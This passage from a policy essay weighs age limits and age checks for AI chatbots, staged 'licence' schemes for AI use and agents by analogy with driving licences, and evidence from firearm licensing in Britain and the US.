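ChatGPT is open to users aged 13 and over. That limit is common online because a US law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, requires a parent's consent before a service collects personal data from anyone younger. Claude is open only to adults. Character.AI, a companion service, announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user and pressure from regulators.

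Laws on chatbots mostly regulate what the service does and leave minors free to use it:

| Place | Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California | Companion chatbot law (SB 243), from January 2026 | A suicide and self-harm protocol. For users known to be minors, a reminder at least every three hours and steps to prevent sexual images |
| New York | AI companion law, from November 2025 | A suicide and self-harm protocol, and regular reminders that the companion isn't human |
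| EU | AI Act, from February 2025 for this rule | No AI that distorts behaviour by exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation, where significant harm is likely |
| UK | Online Safety Act, from July 2025 for its child safety duties | Effective age checks for pornography and for content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, on services the Act covers |
| Australia | Industry codes, from March 2026 | Companion chatbots must keep sexual and self-harm content from children, including through age checks |
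| China | Generative AI measures, from August 2023 | Steps to stop minors becoming over-reliant on AI or addicted to it |

The EU's rule protects people who are vulnerable because of a lasting characteristic or a social situation, but it doesn't mention passing crises. The laws in California and New York do deal with crises, but some of California's protections apply only if the company knows that the user is a minor, which gives the company a reason not to find out.

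The UK's Act has a different gap. Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines, pornography and services where users share content with one another, so a private conversation with a chatbot could fall outside it. Ministers have since promised to close the gap.

Some politicians want to exclude minors altogether. The GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Senate, would ban AI companions for under-18s and require age verification. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents agree. In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed requiring a guardian's consent before a minor could use an AI service for emotional companionship. It also proposed that a human take over the conversation when any user expressed an intention to commit suicide.

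In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might stop minors from using conversational AI at all. His worry was reasonable, since no company can promise that a general chatbot will never say anything harmful.

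### How often age checks are wrong

As of March 2026, OpenAI's age-prediction software mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, according to The Decoder, which cites the Wall Street Journal. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, the software would treat about 12 million of them as adults.

Catching more minors would mean misclassifying more adults. If the software wrongly flagged 2% of 900 million adults, it would put 18 million in the version for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who ended up there and resented having to hand over more personal details to prove their age.

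Estimating age from a face is also imprecise. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST tested six programs and found that the best was off by an average of 3.1 years on visa photographs. That is good enough to tell a 10-year-old from a 30-year-old, but not a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. A provider can require people who look close to the age limit to show an identity document instead, but that burden falls mostly on young adults.

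An adult mistaken for a minor loses more with some providers than with others. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that users whom the software judges to be minors keep their accounts but move to the teen version, which they can leave by giving a selfie or an ID to Persona, an outside company. An adult misjudged by OpenAI loses some role-play and a few features, while an adult misjudged by Anthropic loses the whole account until they pass a check. Anthropic therefore needs a more accurate detector or a very quick appeal.

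Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. These limits reduce the privacy risk but don't remove it. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into an outside support firm's systems and may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal an age decision. People without a passport or driving licence may have no other way to prove their age when the selfie check gets it wrong.

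### Refusing access or changing the service

A provider worried about a user can refuse access or change what the user gets. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the second approach. The teen version limits sexual and violent content, avoids romantic language and reminds users to take breaks. Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

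The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, an independent test, found serious faults in the teen version. Testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The new version refused explicit sexual role-play, as promised, but failed to refer users to crisis support in more than one in four of the cases where it should have. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no alert arrived. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged the claim.

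OpenAI disputes the results. It told the Associated Press that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That might explain the missing alerts, but not obviously the missed referrals. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which receives money from OpenAI. If anything, that makes the harsh verdict more believable.

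The institute concluded that teenagers should stay off ChatGPT until it is safe. But a teenager who can't use ChatGPT may turn to a chatbot with no protections, or to nobody. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* notes that four in ten US teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year reported receiving no mental health services. A chatbot that gives the right referral three times in four is a bad crisis service, but for some of these teenagers it might be better than no help. It would be worse than no help if its other answers encouraged self-harm, so a regulator should look at what the failures contain as well as how many there are.

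OpenAI reported that an October 2025 update raised the share of acceptable answers from 77% to 91% on a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The company wrote the standard and ran the test itself, but the size of the change suggests that when a model responds badly to a user in crisis, the cause is often a product fault that the company can fix.

Making a chatbot less personal by default could also reduce attachment, apparently without making its answers less useful. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful. Some users would enjoy a less personal chatbot less, but adults could have the option of turning the warmth back up.

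The case for time limits is weaker. Zhao and colleagues found that the benefit of giving up AI didn't depend on how many minutes a day people had used it, although those who had held an account for longer benefited more. A strict daily limit would also treat six hours of programming the same as six hours of talking to an AI companion. A reminder is easier to defend because, like Mill's warning about the bridge, it leaves the choice to the user.

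Cutting people off from an AI can also harm them. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 when a company shut down, restricted or changed an AI that people used as a companion. Posts in the related Reddit communities immediately showed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal expression. The increases tended to be larger when users lost more of the relationship and when the company did less to help them through the change.

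Reddit posts are an imperfect measure of how people feel, and the people who post may be the most upset. Do and colleagues also included only changes that drew documented complaints or took the companion away completely, so their estimate probably exaggerates the effect of a typical change. Even so, a ban meant to protect lonely people could hurt some of them, which Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds would call a pathogenic vulnerability.

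### A 16-year-old programmer

Suppose a 16-year-old wants an AI model's help coding an app that reads bus timetables aloud for blind passengers. OpenAI's announcement of the teen version mentions a similar project by Crystal Yang, a teenager in Texas who used ChatGPT to help develop audio games for blind students, which have reached 200,000 users.

The programmer belongs to a vulnerable group, but Goodin's question is what the programmer is vulnerable *to*. Only some uses of the product risk emotional dependence. Debugging a timetable is unlikely to cause it, but the programmer could use the same account to talk about a break-up.

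Anthropic's rule excludes the programmer from Claude entirely. The rule is simple, and it means the company doesn't have to build a version for teenagers. But the programmer can tick a box claiming to be 18 and, if the software doesn't detect the lie, use the adult version with no protections for minors. A strict age limit therefore works worst for teenagers who are willing to lie, who may be the ones who most need the protections.

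OpenAI's approach suits this case better. The programmer can give a true age and still get help with the code, while the limits apply to romantic role-play and similar uses. The homework reminders might be annoying, but they are a minor drawback. The approach depends on the protections working, though, and the institute's tests suggest that OpenAI still has a lot of work to do on them. If the programmer asked for a version that writes working cyberattacks, the provider would have a different reason for caution, because the people at risk would be strangers rather than the programmer.

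### An isolated adult

Suppose a 61-year-old widower rarely leaves home and talks to a companion app for four hours every evening. He knows it is software. His daughter, who lives abroad, thinks he should stop.

Mill would leave him alone, and the evidence gives no strong reason to disagree. The people who became less lonely without AI in Zhao and colleagues' trial mostly had relatives, friends or colleagues to turn to, but he may not, and losing the app might leave him with four empty hours. The app may also be one reason he has stopped looking for company. Nobody has run a trial that would settle this for someone like him, and his own view of what helps should count for a lot.

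Soft paternalism would still allow the company to remind him now and then how long he has been talking, and to suggest a local group. If he wrote that he wanted to join his wife, the app should respond at once with a helpline and, if the service has one, a trained person. If he came to believe that the app was his wife, his choice to keep using it would be much less voluntary, and a temporary restriction would be easier to defend.

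Regulating a company's own conduct requires less caution. If an app is designed to plead with a user whenever he tries to log off, a law against that design would restrict the company and leave him free to talk for as long as he likes. Nobody would have to decide that he can't run his own life, because he never asked for software that makes it hard to leave. Some users might enjoy the pleading, and a regulator could let them switch it on, as long as it is off by default.

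He is most exposed if the company decides to close the app. Goodin's principle would then give the company a duty to him, because he depends on a decision only it can make. The company could give him several months' notice, let him save his conversations, and tell him where else he can find companionship.

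## Competence: the comparison with driving licences

Someone who is neither vulnerable nor malicious can still hurt other people by using an AI system badly. Governments license drivers to prevent this kind of harm on the road, which suggests licensing AI users too. But a driving licence combines several conditions, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### What a driving licence consists of

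| Part | What it does on the road | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | Keeps the youngest from driving | Age limit on accounts |
| Theory and practical tests | Check knowledge and basic control | An exam, or a task done under observation |
| Vehicle classes | Require a separate test for a lorry or motorcycle | Separate permission for agents or hacking tools |
| Staged privileges | Keep new drivers out of riskier situations | Fewer permissions for new users |
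| Medical rules | Stop people driving with, say, uncontrolled seizures | Limits during a mental health crisis |
| Registration | Links each vehicle to a keeper | An identifier that links an agent to an account |
| Compulsory insurance | Pays the victims of crashes | Cover for damage an agent does |
| Withdrawal | Takes dangerous drivers off the road | Closing an account |

Of the requirements for driving, only the tests measure competence directly. Insurance, for example, helps someone hit by a skilled driver just as much as someone hit by a bad one.

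Northern Ireland started a new licensing scheme on October 1, 2026 that makes more use of stages, as Jervis reported in *Extra restrictions on young drivers as UK’s first graduated licence scheme launches*. Learner car drivers must now wait six months before taking the test, according to the Department for Infrastructure's *Green light for Graduated Driver Licensing from October* (2026). They must also complete a training programme and have an instructor or supervising driver sign their logbook, as nidirect's *What Graduated Driver Licensing means for learner drivers* explains. After passing, they display an "R" plate for two years, and those under 24 also face limits at first on carrying passengers between 11pm and 6am. The scheme also abolishes an old 45mph speed limit for learners and new drivers, so it isn't stricter in every way.

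### What reduces crashes

Staged driving licences seem to reduce crashes. *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) reviewed 34 studies and found that crash rates fell in every place studied. Among 16-year-olds, the median first-year fall was 15.5% for all crashes and 21% for crashes that injured someone. Each figure comes from only five studies, and the injury results ranged from 2% to 46%. A separate meta-analysis, *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents*, found a 19% reduction in crashes, also from five studies, and rated the evidence as low quality.

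Russell and colleagues' figures are rates per head of population, so they include the effect of fewer teenagers driving. Suppose that 500 of a town's 1,000 16-year-olds drive, and that 10% of those drivers crash in a year, making 50 crashes. If a new rule makes 75 of the drivers wait until they are older, the other 425 will have about 42 crashes. The crash rate per head falls by 15%, even though the remaining drivers are no better at driving.

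A delay can also move crashes to a later age. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* cites studies that link strict staged licensing to fewer fatal crashes at 16 but more at 18. In most US states the rules end at 18, so some people may wait until then and start driving with less practice.

Reviews of staged licences don't all agree. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of such reviews, lists one from 1999 as finding no reduction. But Russell and colleagues explain that the 1999 review could assess only New Zealand's programme. Injury crashes among teenage drivers fell by 7% to 8% there, and the reviewers thought they had too little data for a firm conclusion. The later review by Russell and colleagues is the better guide because it covers 21 programmes, though it can't show which restrictions matter most.

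Teaching people to drive has a much worse record. *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts and Kwan, 2001) reviewed trials of courses for teenagers. In one trial, 27.5% of the students who took a course went on to crash, compared with 26.7% of those who didn't. In another, the figures were 16% and 14.5%. Both differences could be due to chance, but the courses also led students to get their licences earlier, which gave them more time on the road.

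Courses for people who already have a licence do no better. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker, Roberts and colleagues, 2003) pooled 15 trials that counted crashes. Drivers who took a course were about 2% less likely to crash than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 4% less likely to 1% more likely, so the courses may have prevented none.

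*Is driver education contributing towards road safety?* (Akbari, Lankarani and colleagues, 2021) compared seven systematic reviews and concluded that driver education improves skills and knowledge but doesn't reduce crashes or injuries. However, one of the seven reviews reported fewer crashes among older drivers who took courses tailored to them.

Some researchers think this verdict is too harsh. The best-known trial of driving lessons, in DeKalb County, Georgia, reported its results in 1983. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2025) says a later analysis of the trial's data found 13.1% fewer crashes in the first six months of driving, the most dangerous period, but the benefit didn't last. Walshe and colleagues are running a new trial with about 1,000 teenagers in Pennsylvania, which compares six hours of professional lessons, two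 hours of online hazard training, and a course on unrelated topics. They expect to finish collecting data in December 2027.

The same group had already studied 136,643 people who applied for licences in Ohio, where applicants under 18 need 24 hours of classes, eight hours with a professional instructor, 50 hours of practice and six months with a learner's permit. Older applicants need none of these. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022) found in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* that people licensed at 16 crashed 27% less in their first two months than people licensed at 18, after adjusting for test performance and neighbourhood income and education. But people licensed between 21 and 24 were also exempt from the training requirements and crashed about as rarely as the 16-year-olds, so something else about 18-year-olds may explain part of the gap.

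The Ohio data also suggest that the driving test measures something useful. Each failed attempt before passing was associated with 11% more crashes in the first two months. By that estimate, someone who passes on the fourth attempt has about 37% more crashes in that period than someone who passes on the first, yet both get the same licence.

### LaFollette's conditions

The philosopher Hugh LaFollette argued in *Licensing Parents* (1980) that the state should require a licence for an activity if the activity can harm other people, doing it safely takes competence, and the state has a reasonably reliable way to test for that competence. Driving and surgery meet all three conditions, and he thought that raising children does too.

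People can reject that last conclusion and still find the conditions useful. LaFollette didn't expect a perfect test, since good drivers sometimes freeze and bad ones get lucky. He wanted to exclude only very bad parents, and to let anyone who failed try again. But he thought that if the tests for an activity were faulty enough, the state should stop licensing it until it had better ones.

LaFollette also argued that people have a right to drive only if they are competent, so refusing an incompetent applicant violates no right. Supporters of a right to compute would reply that using a computer is more like speaking than driving. LaFollette pointed out that even free speech has limits, such as the law against slander. That example doesn't help his case much, because courts punish slander afterwards and nobody needs a licence to speak.

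AI use only sometimes meets the condition about harm. Almost every car journey puts strangers at risk, but someone who plans a holiday with ChatGPT risks little more than booking a bad hotel. A lawyer who files a precedent that the model invented can harm a client, and a manager who lets an agent run the payroll can harm everyone on it. LaFollette's argument therefore supports, at most, licensing particular uses of AI.

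### Whether competence protects people from AI's mistakes

People who use AI can make mistakes through overreliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as relying on language models beyond what their capabilities warrant. Evidence from medicine suggests that competence helps, but that the competence that helps is mostly in medicine itself.

In one experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that when a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped a lot, but the very experienced readers still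 got more than half of those cases wrong.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that residents with more training had about 91% lower odds of being misled. The sample is too small for the exact figure to be reliable, but the direction is the same. Medical licences already test this kind of knowledge, whereas a general AI licence would test something else.

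The product's design may matter as much as the user's skill. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions alone and then with a model's help. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer about 65% of the time. This fell to 35% when the model cited sources that seemed to support its answer, and rose to 92% when it didn't. Citations also made physicians more willing to accept correct advice, so removing citations would do harm too. A developer could instead check that each source supports the answer, which would help every user without requiring an exam.

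### Whether training helps

The most discouraging result on training comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports what happened when researchers gave some of them GPT-4, and gave others GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts. Some consultants did tasks that suited GPT-4, while others did a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly:

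| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score, suitable tasks | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Correct answers, unsuitable task | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Coherence score, unsuitable task | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the unsuitable task, the trained consultants were wrong most often, but their answers read best, so a manager skimming them might not notice the errors. BCG suggested that training had made people overconfident, but added that this doesn't mean all training is ineffective. The difference between 71% and 60% could also be partly luck, since each group had only about 120 people and the difference is just short of statistical significance by a standard calculation.

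Training that targets a particular mistake may do better. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied chatbots' tendency to echo what users already think. They had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. When people passed their own mistakes on to the assistant, its advice got worse, and so did their final rankings. After training in prompting, the assistant copied people's wrong rankings less often, but their mistakes still influenced its advice. Everyone received some kind of training, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

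People can also learn about AI without learning to resist its mistakes. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model scored higher on AI literacy than a control group (55.2 to 51.4), but no better on the questions about AI persuasion. In a trial described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a warning made people trust AI less in general, but the AI's false statements influenced their reasoning just as much. Driver education similarly improves knowledge without reducing crashes.

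None of these studies tested a full course, and none measured harm to other people. A longer course with plenty of practice might work. But a government that wants to make millions of people take one should first run a trial that measures the mistakes people make afterwards rather than their exam marks.

LaFollette's remaining condition requires a reliable test. A multiple-choice test on how language models work would probably be a poor one, because it would measure the kind of knowledge that didn't protect people in these trials. A practical exam looks more promising. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes a study in which 77 people did everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, with a model that researchers had set up to give plausible but false information. The users who relied on it too much often pasted whole paragraphs and didn't read the task properly, while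 the more careful ones understood the task first and checked details.

An examiner could plant errors in a model's answers and count how many a candidate misses. But candidates may be more careful in an exam than at work, just as learners drive more slowly next to an examiner. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* adds that a model's answer can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. An exam could include only questions with clear answers, but many real decisions have no clear answer.

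### Proposals for an AI driver's licence

The mildest version is a voluntary certificate. In Gulf News' *Do we need “licence” to use AI chatbots like ChatGPT?*, Hussam Al Hamadi, who directs a master's programme in cybersecurity at the University of Dubai, suggests that an accessible course could teach people about false answers, privacy and responsible use. He doubts that every user needs an official licence. He also assumes that driving licences reduce accidents, which is probably true of staged licences, but it is much less clear that driving lessons do.

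A stricter proposal would make the licence compulsory for anyone using an advanced system, and divide the work like this:

- An international body such as ISO, which writes technical standards, would set the requirements.
- Independent organisations would run the course and the exam.
- Governments would audit those organisations, and penalise both unlicensed users and the companies that serve them.

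Study and examination for the licence would take about five to twelve hours, perhaps online, and the fee would be low or subsidised. One licence would cover every advanced system, because separate classes of licence might soon be out of date. There would be no background checks, because they would slow the scheme down and make it less popular. Ideally the licence would be permanent, but fast progress in AI might require an expiry date.

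Parts of a licensing system like the one for driving already exist. PhysioNet, a collection of medical data run from MIT, requires researchers to complete a course on research with human data before using its restricted patient records. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required companies that use AI to make sure their staff knew enough about it, but didn't require an exam or a personal licence.

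If a billion people each spent five to twelve hours on a course to get an AI licence, they would use 2.5 to 6 million years of full-time work. If only 1% of them needed a licence, the total would be 25,000 to 60,000 years. That could be worthwhile if the course prevented enough harm, but nobody has shown that such a course prevents any.

The proposal also defines advanced systems strangely. The definition would cover systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, a category based mostly on what people use a system for, such as hiring or education. A recruiter who ranks job applications with a simple model would need a licence, while someone looking for software flaws with GPT-6 Astra might not. Capability thresholds based on tests for dangerous abilities would fit the proposal's aim much better.

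Another weakness is that independent organisations would compete for candidates, which would give them a reason to make their exams easier to pass. The proposal's argument for competition is that the cheapest and most convenient course would win, but the auditors would have to check pass rates and set some of the questions themselves to keep the exams from becoming too easy.

Some critics object on principle that every licence ultimately rests on force, since the state will fine or jail people who ignore it. The same is true of all laws, so the objection only shows that a licence needs a good reason.

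A more serious objection is that committees and pressure groups would write the exam, and that established companies would use it to keep out competitors. A large AI company could easily build licence checks into its sign-up process, while a small one might struggle. Critics also object to giving China and Russia a vote on what software people elsewhere can use. An ISO standard normally becomes law only where a government adopts it, so a country could refuse a bad one. The scheme would then lose some of the uniformity its designers want.

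### Where the comparison breaks down

A compulsory licence is limited as a way to reduce misuse, because misuse is often deliberate and an exam can't detect bad intentions. The course might even help people planning fraud get better at using AI. A licence could still deter some of them by linking their use to a name, but an identity check would do that without the course. Deciding who is fit to have access is a different task from testing competence, and it is more like firearm authorisation than driver licensing.

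AI also changes much faster than cars. Car controls have barely changed in decades, so someone who passed the test in 1990 can still drive a new car. But AI models improved so much on AISI's hacking tests between April and December 2026 that a course written in the spring would have been wrong about the models' limits by the winter. Some habits should stay useful for longer, such as keeping backups and reading a source before citing it, but teaching them would not take twelve hours.

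A passenger in a driverless taxi doesn't need a licence, because the company is responsible for how the car drives. AI agents are currently between the taxi and an ordinary car, because they do part of the work themselves but OpenAI tells users in its terms to supervise them. Supervising a system that is usually right is difficult, as the radiologists' experiment showed. As agents become more reliable, their users will probably catch fewer of the remaining mistakes, and it will make more sense to test the agent than the person watching it.

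### Which parts are worth borrowing

Vehicle classes would transfer well to AI if they depended on what a system is allowed to do. Classes based on model names or types would soon be out of date, as the designers of the compulsory licence feared. But the differences between drafting an email and sending it, and between reading a bank balance and moving money, will last. Ordinary chat would need no licence, just as nobody needs one to ride a bicycle.

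Staged privileges are even more promising, because they limit the damage people can do while they learn, and so don't depend on teaching. Suppose a small business starts using an agent to answer customers. For the first month, the agent can only write drafts. If the owner approves nearly all of them unchanged, it can reply to simple questions on its own, and later it can give refunds of up to $50. The provider can enforce these limits in software, which is easier than policing when teenagers drive and how many passengers they carry.

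The stages should depend on the agent as well as the owner. If the provider replaces the model, the owner's experience with the old one is less relevant, so the agent should probably go back to smaller refunds for a while. The limits also shouldn't be so tiresome that people avoid them, as some young Americans may do by waiting until they are 18 to get a driving licence. A business fed up with approving drafts could move to a provider with no stages or run an open-weight model itself.

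A single provider can easily withdraw a user's access, but the user can then open an account with another provider. A driving ban works better because it applies to every car. Providers could share a list of banned users, though anyone listed by mistake would then lose access to all of those providers.

Insurance covers accidents that the other conditions fail to prevent. Suppose that each year 1 in 1,000 businesses has an agent that does $500,000 of damage to its customers. The expected cost is $500 per business, so an insurer might charge $650 a year, with a discount for businesses that keep backups and limit what their agents can do. The discount would reward careful use without the state having to define it. Compulsory cover makes most sense for businesses whose agents handle other people's money or data, and much less for someone who uses a chatbot for homework.

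Insurers would have trouble pricing cover for AI agents. They have a century of data on car crashes and very little on agents, and car crashes don't usually happen all at once. If 10,000 insured businesses used the same agent and a faulty update made each of them cause $500,000 in damage at the same time, the insurer would owe $5 billion after collecting $6.5 million in premiums. It would have to cap its payouts or insist that its customers not all depend on the same model.

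## Fitness and purpose: the comparison with firearm authorisation

Unlike driving examiners, police in Great Britain ask why a person is applying and whether they have ever threatened anyone before letting them own a rifle, because someone who shoots well can still be a danger to other people.

### Getting a gun in Great Britain

In Britain, local police forces issue certificates for rifles and shotguns. According to the *Guide on firearms licensing law* from the Home Office, the interior ministry, they do this instead of a central body because they have local information about applicants. Handguns are prohibited weapons, so anyone who wants one needs special permission from the Home Office or the Scottish Government.

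The Home Office's *Firearms Licensing* (2025) is guidance that police must take into account, and they need clear reasons to depart from it. Under this guidance and the Firearms Act 1968, a first application involves these checks:

1. **Background.** Police search their databases for convictions, intelligence and links to terrorism. Applicants who have lived abroad for more than six months in a row need a check from that country too, and police normally refuse them if no check is available.
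2. **Medical information.** A doctor with access to the applicant's medical record reports any relevant condition, such as depression, dementia or alcohol abuse. The doctor doesn't recommend a decision.
3. **Referees.** Two people who have known the applicant for at least two years answer questions about the applicant's character. Relatives, police employees and gun dealers can't be referees.
4. **Home visit.** Police interview the applicant, and normally interview the applicant's partner and the rest of the household separately. They also inspect the place where the gun will be kept.
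5. **Good reason.** The applicant explains what the gun is for, such as controlling pests on a farm or shooting targets at a club.

If something worries the police, they can also ask for a drug test, look into the applicant's finances or talk to former partners.

A certificate lasts five years, and the checks continue during that time. The holder's doctor puts a marker on the medical record as a reminder to consider telling the police about any relevant new condition. Police can visit unannounced, seize guns and revoke the certificate, and the holder can appeal to a court. At renewal, police repeat the background check, ask for new medical information and find out why an applicant has changed referees.

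All this still depends on the police using the information well. In 2021 a man in Plymouth killed five people with a shotgun he held legally. Police had taken the gun away after he assaulted two teenagers, but gave it back a few weeks before the killings. Another check would probably have made little difference, because the police already knew about the assault.

### Buying a handgun in Connecticut

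Under US federal law, a licensed dealer sends a buyer's details to the FBI for a check that usually takes minutes. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* explains that if the FBI hasn't finished after three business days, the sale can go ahead. Federal law doesn't require a check for sales between private individuals.

Since 1995, Connecticut has required people to get a permit before they buy a handgun, even from a private seller. Applicants must be at least 21. They have to apply in person, according to CT Mirror, and Connecticut Public's *Connecticut and Missouri a Contrast in Gun Policy and Gun Suicide Rates* (2015) reports that they must also pass a background check and complete eight hours of safety training. The state checks for court-ordered psychiatric confinement but doesn't require a doctor's report.

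A Connecticut certificate to buy handguns lasts five years, and the state can revoke it if the holder commits a disqualifying crime. Buyers don't have to say why they want a gun, and no officer inspects their homes, although a separate law covers safe storage. Connecticut therefore checks fitness much less thoroughly than Great Britain does, and doesn't check purpose at all.

Missouri had a simpler permit law from 1921, under which handgun buyers applied in person at the local sheriff's office. The state repealed it in 2007, so researchers could study the effects of ending a permit requirement as well as introducing one.

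### What happened to gun deaths

Researchers can't randomly assign gun laws to states, so they estimate what would have happened without a law. In *Association between Connecticut's permit-to-purchase handgun law and homicides*, Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues (2015) built a "synthetic" Connecticut, a weighted mix of other states chosen because its murder rate had closely followed Connecticut's before 1995. The mix predicted 740 gun murders over the next ten years, according to WTVR (2015), but Connecticut had 444, or 40% fewer. Murders by other means didn't fall, so a general decline in violence is a less likely explanation.

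In *Weak Bloomberg Study Draws Unfounded Conclusions* (2015), the gun industry's trade association, NSSF, accused the researchers of cherry-picking years and choosing convenient variables. In *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*, McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues later used the same method on data up to 2017 and estimated a fall of 27.8%. The size of the estimate seems to depend on choices like these, but a fall of more than a quarter is still large.

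McCourt and colleagues estimated that Missouri had 47.3% more gun homicides than expected after it repealed its handgun permit law. But other homicides were also 18.1% higher than expected, which the repeal shouldn't have caused. If whatever raised those homicides also raised gun homicides by 18.1%, the remaining increase is about 25% (1.473 / 1.181 ≈ 1.25).

That correction is rough, but Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019) got a similar answer more carefully in *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design*. They compared Missouri with two groups of states, one with lower gun homicide rates before the repeal and one with higher rates. If a recession, for example, causes the most extra killings in states that are already violent, comparing Missouri with the calmer states will exaggerate the effect of the repeal, and comparing it with the more violent states will understate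 it. The true effect should be between the two results, which were increases of 17% and 27%.

This method can't rule out the effects of other changes that happened only in Missouri. The state also lowered its minimum age for carrying a concealed gun in 2011 and 2014, according to *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022). Another weakness is that Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins University is an author of all three homicide studies.

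Gun suicides followed the same pattern. Connecticut Public reports on a study that linked Connecticut's law to a 15.4% fall and Missouri's repeal to a 16.1% rise. Degli Esposti and colleagues note that a second method found a similar fall in Connecticut but didn't reproduce the rise in Missouri.

John Lott, a prominent critic of gun control, objected to WTVR that about ten states had similar laws and the researchers had looked at only one. Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, partly answers him with data on 48 states from 1976 to 2022:

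| Law | Change in gun homicide rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Permit required to buy any gun | −18.3% | −32.0% to −1.9% |
| Background check at every sale, but no permit | +3.7% | −5.3% to +13.6% |

Siegel suggests that permits may do more because applicants usually have to deal with the police in person, and because police check state records, which show restraining orders and lesser violent offences better than federal records do. But only seven states adopted a permit law of this kind, and by 2022 each had between 39 and 79 gun laws, compared with one in Missouri. Siegel adjusted for three other types of gun law, so many others could explain part of the difference.

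### How strong the evidence is

RAND (2026), a US research organisation, finished a ten-year review of gun policy in January. The last edition covers 207 studies, and in it RAND is more confident than before that permit laws may reduce homicides. Even so, RAND rates this evidence only as "limited", according to Napoletano's *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (2026). RAND's *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020) used that rating when at least one sound study had found a significant effect and no equally good study had contradicted it.

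According to Napoletano, RAND is more confident about background checks than about permits. It found "moderate" evidence that checks by dealers reduce gun homicides and that extending them to private sales reduces total homicides. This is hard to reconcile with Siegel's result for checks without permits. But RAND's ratings measure confidence in an effect, not its size, so permits could still save more lives than checks even if the evidence for them is weaker.

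More studies may not settle what effect gun laws have. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* points out that researchers have only 50 states to compare, and that homicides and mass shootings are statistically rare. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* notes that guns used in crimes in strict states often come from more permissive ones, which could make a strict law look less effective than it would be if every state had it.

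These studies also can't show which part of a permit law works. Connecticut's law combines a visit to the authorities, a background check, a course and a minimum age. The course may be the least useful part. Donohue, Benavides and colleagues (2024) studied permits to carry concealed guns and found that more hours of training or higher fees made no real difference to violent crime, gun theft or accidental shootings. Carrying a gun isn't the same as buying one, but the result fits the disappointing record of driver education.

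For AI, the biggest gap is that the evidence from Connecticut and Missouri doesn't test whether asking for a good reason prevents harm. The American evidence gives some support for checking who people are and what they have done, but much less for checking why they want a weapon.

### "Shall issue" and "may issue"

US laws on carrying concealed guns come closer to testing purpose. *More Guns, Same Amount of Crime* (VerBruggen, 2022) describes the two main kinds of permit law. Under a "shall issue" law, anyone who meets objective requirements, such as passing a background check and taking a course, must get a permit. Under a "may issue" law, officials can still refuse one. In 1980 the vast majority of states either had "may issue" laws or didn't grant permits at all, but many later switched to "shall issue".

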